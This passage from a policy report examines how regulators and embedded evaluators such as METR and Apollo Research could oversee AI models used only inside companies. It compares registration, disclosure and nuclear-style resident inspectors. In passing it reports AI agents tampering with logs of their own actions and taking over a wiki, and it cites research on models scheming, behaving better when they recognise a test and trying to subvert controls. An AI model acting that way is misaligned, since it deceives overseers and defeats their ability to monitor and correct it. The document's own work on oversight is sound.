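Even a long waiting period can miss a problem if testers don't monitor the right things. Sixty days of testing would have revealed the takeover of the German wiki only if the testers had been checking which websites OpenAI's agents could reach.

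## How an outsider could know that a trigger has been reached

Every trigger and waiting period depends on facts inside a company, such as a test score or the date agents could first change training code. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, so a regulator can learn a lot without the company's help. The regulator has none of this evidence for a model that only staff use.

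### The circular information problem

A regulator normally first establishes that the law covers a company, then demands information, judges whether the company has complied, and penalises it if it hasn't. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use can block this process at the first step. To show that the law covers a model, the regulator may need to know how much computation went into training it, what it can do and how staff use it. But the regulator may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

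Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could demand materials only if it knew which company to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the bill's rules for years by running a powerful model in-house. The department might never find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released something.

Even if a regulator knows about a model, that knowledge goes out of date. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February retraining it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company has nothing to report if it judged each change immaterial. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must reassess a model when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined their case for its safety, but a company that never considers its small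 changes together may never have such grounds.

One solution is to measure change since the last full assessment instead of since the day before, much as Anna Wang's proposed waiting period does. The company would still make the comparison itself.

### What each remedy would reveal

Take Fennimore, the invented company that never releases its frontier model. Six remedies would tell an outsider very different things about that model:

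| Remedy | What an outsider would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | That Fennimore is building frontier models | Says nothing about any particular model |
| Periodic summaries | Fennimore's own view of the risk | Leaves out the test results behind it |
| Detailed disclosure | What the model does, how capable it is and what safeguards it has | Hard to check from outside |
| Usage records | When staff got access, what the model changed and what permissions it had | Someone needs the right and the skill to read them |
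| Whistleblowers | Whatever the employee knows, including things Fennimore hid | Nobody may come forward |
| Evaluators inside the company | Whether Fennimore's statements match what happens | Fennimore can refuse to let them in |

Registration addresses the circular problem most directly because it requires companies to identify themselves. New York's form would give the state Fennimore's name and owners. If the form also listed each model above the threshold and the date staff first used it, officials would know what to ask about.

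The quarterly summaries that the state laws require go further, but Kwon and Casper object that officials have to accept them without verification, and suggest requiring the underlying test data and methods as well.

They also suggest that companies keep auditable records of changes to a model, tests of its abilities and incidents, for regulators to inspect periodically. These records could show when most triggers were reached. A company creates an access log before anyone knows it will matter, so the log is harder to slant than a summary written for officials. Filing checkpoint fingerprints would help an inspector match the records to the right model. However, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs of their own actions in July 2026, so a company would need to store a copy where its agents could not reach it.

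Whistleblowers may be the only reliable source if a company is hiding something. But an employee has to recognise the problem, realise that it matters legally and accept the risk to their career before reporting it. Employees also tend to report what has gone wrong, so officials would learn little about how the company normally uses its models.

### Four categories of disclosure

What detailed disclosure should contain is the subject of a paper by Charnock and colleagues from a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They sort the information into four categories, each of which could help to date some triggers:

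| Category | What the company would report | Triggers it could help to date |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How in-house models relate to released ones and differ from them in ability; scores on tests relevant to AI research; the share of in-house computing they use | Capability threshold; running computation |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; how much of their work on training code an expert reviews | Use in building a successor |
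| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Near misses, indirectly, by showing whether the company would notice one |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; rules for staff; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its rules | Permissions |

To track capabilities, Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies report scores on two public benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, after each major update to an in-house model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that the best models may soon score too high for these tests to distinguish between them. They also worry about publishing how much computing power goes to in-house models, because competitors who saw the figure jump might speed up their own research. A company could publish a rough figure and give the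 exact one to a regulator in confidence.

They divide information about usage in a similar way. For example, the public would learn that models write training data, while regulators or trusted evaluators would learn which parts of the training process use the data and how much freedom the models have.

Disclosing safety mitigations requires more care, since a detailed account of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues consider it fairly safe to publish how a company trains a model to behave well, but would share details of its monitors only with trusted third parties.

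The main danger in governance is that a company might avoid looking closely at its own practices so that it has nothing embarrassing to disclose. A company with weak rules could also defend them by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones.

If companies will not report everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items:

- the worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and what it plans to do about them
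- how the abilities of in-house models differ from those of public ones
- the safeguards on in-house models
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how

The share of changes that are reviewed and a sudden lead over public models would be the most useful signs for detecting triggers. The share is a guide to how much the company relies on its internal models, and a sudden lead suggests that a capability threshold may be close.

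Companies already publish some of this information in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but Fennimore would never publish one. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report on a regular schedule, though they accept that outsiders would struggle to verify it.

### A disputed threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much difference private access can make. The company published a redacted version and gave METR a private one, along with extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

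The two versions of the report also gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

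The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.3 or 1.97. A rule could require companies to publish their estimate and its range, not just which side of a line they think they are on. Disclosure would also need to be quick. METR published its review on November 5, about 16 weeks after the date in question.

### Evaluators inside the company

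METR could question Anthropic's account because METR staff were working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, calls this an embedded assessment. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees who do comparable work, and they usually work in the company's offices.

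Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that the usual alternative to embedded evaluators, testing the final checkpoint shortly before release, comes too late. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before that checkpoint exists. Many of these risks also depend on the controls around a model, which an outsider testing it through an API cannot see. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

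Some evidence suggests that the final checkpoint can be misleading. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite work in which signs of scheming increased during training and then disappeared. During one part of OpenAI o3's training, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would have missed this change.

The GovAI paper sets out seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle:

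| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents; agents' permissions and security controls; alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access like that of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
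| When do assessments happen? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after agreed events, or unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all four before starting |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
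| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board; later, government if both fail |

Triggers are the strongest reason for evaluators to work continuously. A company and its evaluators could agree that certain events, such as a big increase in capability or in agents' permissions, would start a new assessment. But only the company can see most of those events, so the evaluators would depend on it to tell them, which is the same circular problem a regulator faces. Evaluators who are always there have a chance to notice the events themselves.

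Quarterly publication is still slow. Heron, the invented model that Tarrant trained, reached five of its six triggers within eight weeks, so a quarterly report might not appear until after all five had been reached. The paper's rules for escalating problems therefore matter more than its publication schedule when something is urgent. But the paper acknowledges that companies may be reluctant to let evaluators go to the government while the arrangement is voluntary.

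### Which companies have let evaluators in

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research later planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident but needed six. The assessors could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

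In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still redact the evidence, as it did in METR's study of research speed.

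OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. They will study whether models try to subvert the company's controls during training, testing or internal use. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.

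Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. One term he quotes supports this argument, since it bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protection is useful, but the public would still not learn what the missing information was.

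### Secrets and security

Evaluators who work in a company's office will overhear things and may see systems they did not come to examine. Companies reasonably fear that this knowledge will reach competitors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, making them use company computers, restricting what they take away, and barring them from joining a competitor for a time. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor the next day.

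Apollo Research proposes that evaluators examine the sensitive material and publish only their conclusion. This protects secrets, but readers must trust the evaluator instead of the company. The GovAI paper proposes that companies be forbidden to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, and that evaluators say whether the redactions affect their conclusions. METR had the second protection at Anthropic, which is how the public knows that so much evidence is missing.

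Each additional person with access is another target for attackers, who could use a stolen password to copy the weights or remove safety controls. This risk is a stronger argument against remote testing, which often means sending credentials over the internet, than against having evaluators work on the company's machines in its own building.

The legal risk of taking part in embedded assessments is a harder problem. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach. An AI company that invites evaluators in may similarly create documents that its opponents can use in court, while a company that refuses has no such documents to hand over. As long as the assessments are voluntary, this favours the companies that refuse, which are the ones that most need assessing.

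### Independence and the shortage of evaluators

An evaluator paid by the company it assesses has a reason to be lenient. METR took no money from Anthropic for its study, although it used the company's models for free. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, allows evaluators to be paid as long as the payment doesn't depend on their findings. It also rules out ownership by an AI company and other significant business with one.

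The last condition may be hard to meet. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contracting. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour, but an evaluator that its client might buy is not as independent as an auditor should be.

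METR discloses that some of its staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the disclosure and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The paper adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

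METR's review of the August report is some evidence against the charge of softness, since METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. The point about authority still stands, because METR could not make Anthropic act on its doubts.

Few people are qualified to do outside assessments, which makes evaluators' independence harder to protect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the field "relatively nascent". Evaluators need to understand how frontier models work, and most people with that knowledge work for an AI company or know people who do. Rotating evaluators between companies would stop them from getting too close to the companies they assess, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Apollo Research argues that specialists could use their skills at several companies, but only if outside assessment became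 normal practice.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Kwon and Casper note that these inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data. Some of the objections to placing inspectors in AI companies also apply to nuclear plants, which have secrets and serious security risks, yet inspectors work there every day. The industry uses rotation and cooling-off periods to keep them independent.

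Anthropic's six METR evaluators outnumber two NRC inspectors, but the difference in authority is larger. NRC inspectors work for a government agency that licenses the plant and can order it to shut down, and the operator cannot remove them. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Gyges's objection would be much weaker if the law gave evaluators a right of entry and let a regulator choose them. The company could still help to pay, as large developers do under New York's law.

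Inspectors at a plant also have something fixed to inspect, a reactor they can compare with its approved design. An AI model may have changed since the morning, and a dozen copies may be running with different permissions. AI evaluators would have to spend more of their time finding out which versions and copies exist, which is another reason for them to stay permanently and have good records.

The NRC also knows where the reactors are, because a plant needs a licence before it can operate and is too large to hide. An AI company could rent computing power and train a model without telling anyone. A right of entry would help once a company had registered, but a regulator would still need a tip from an insider to find out about a company that hadn't.
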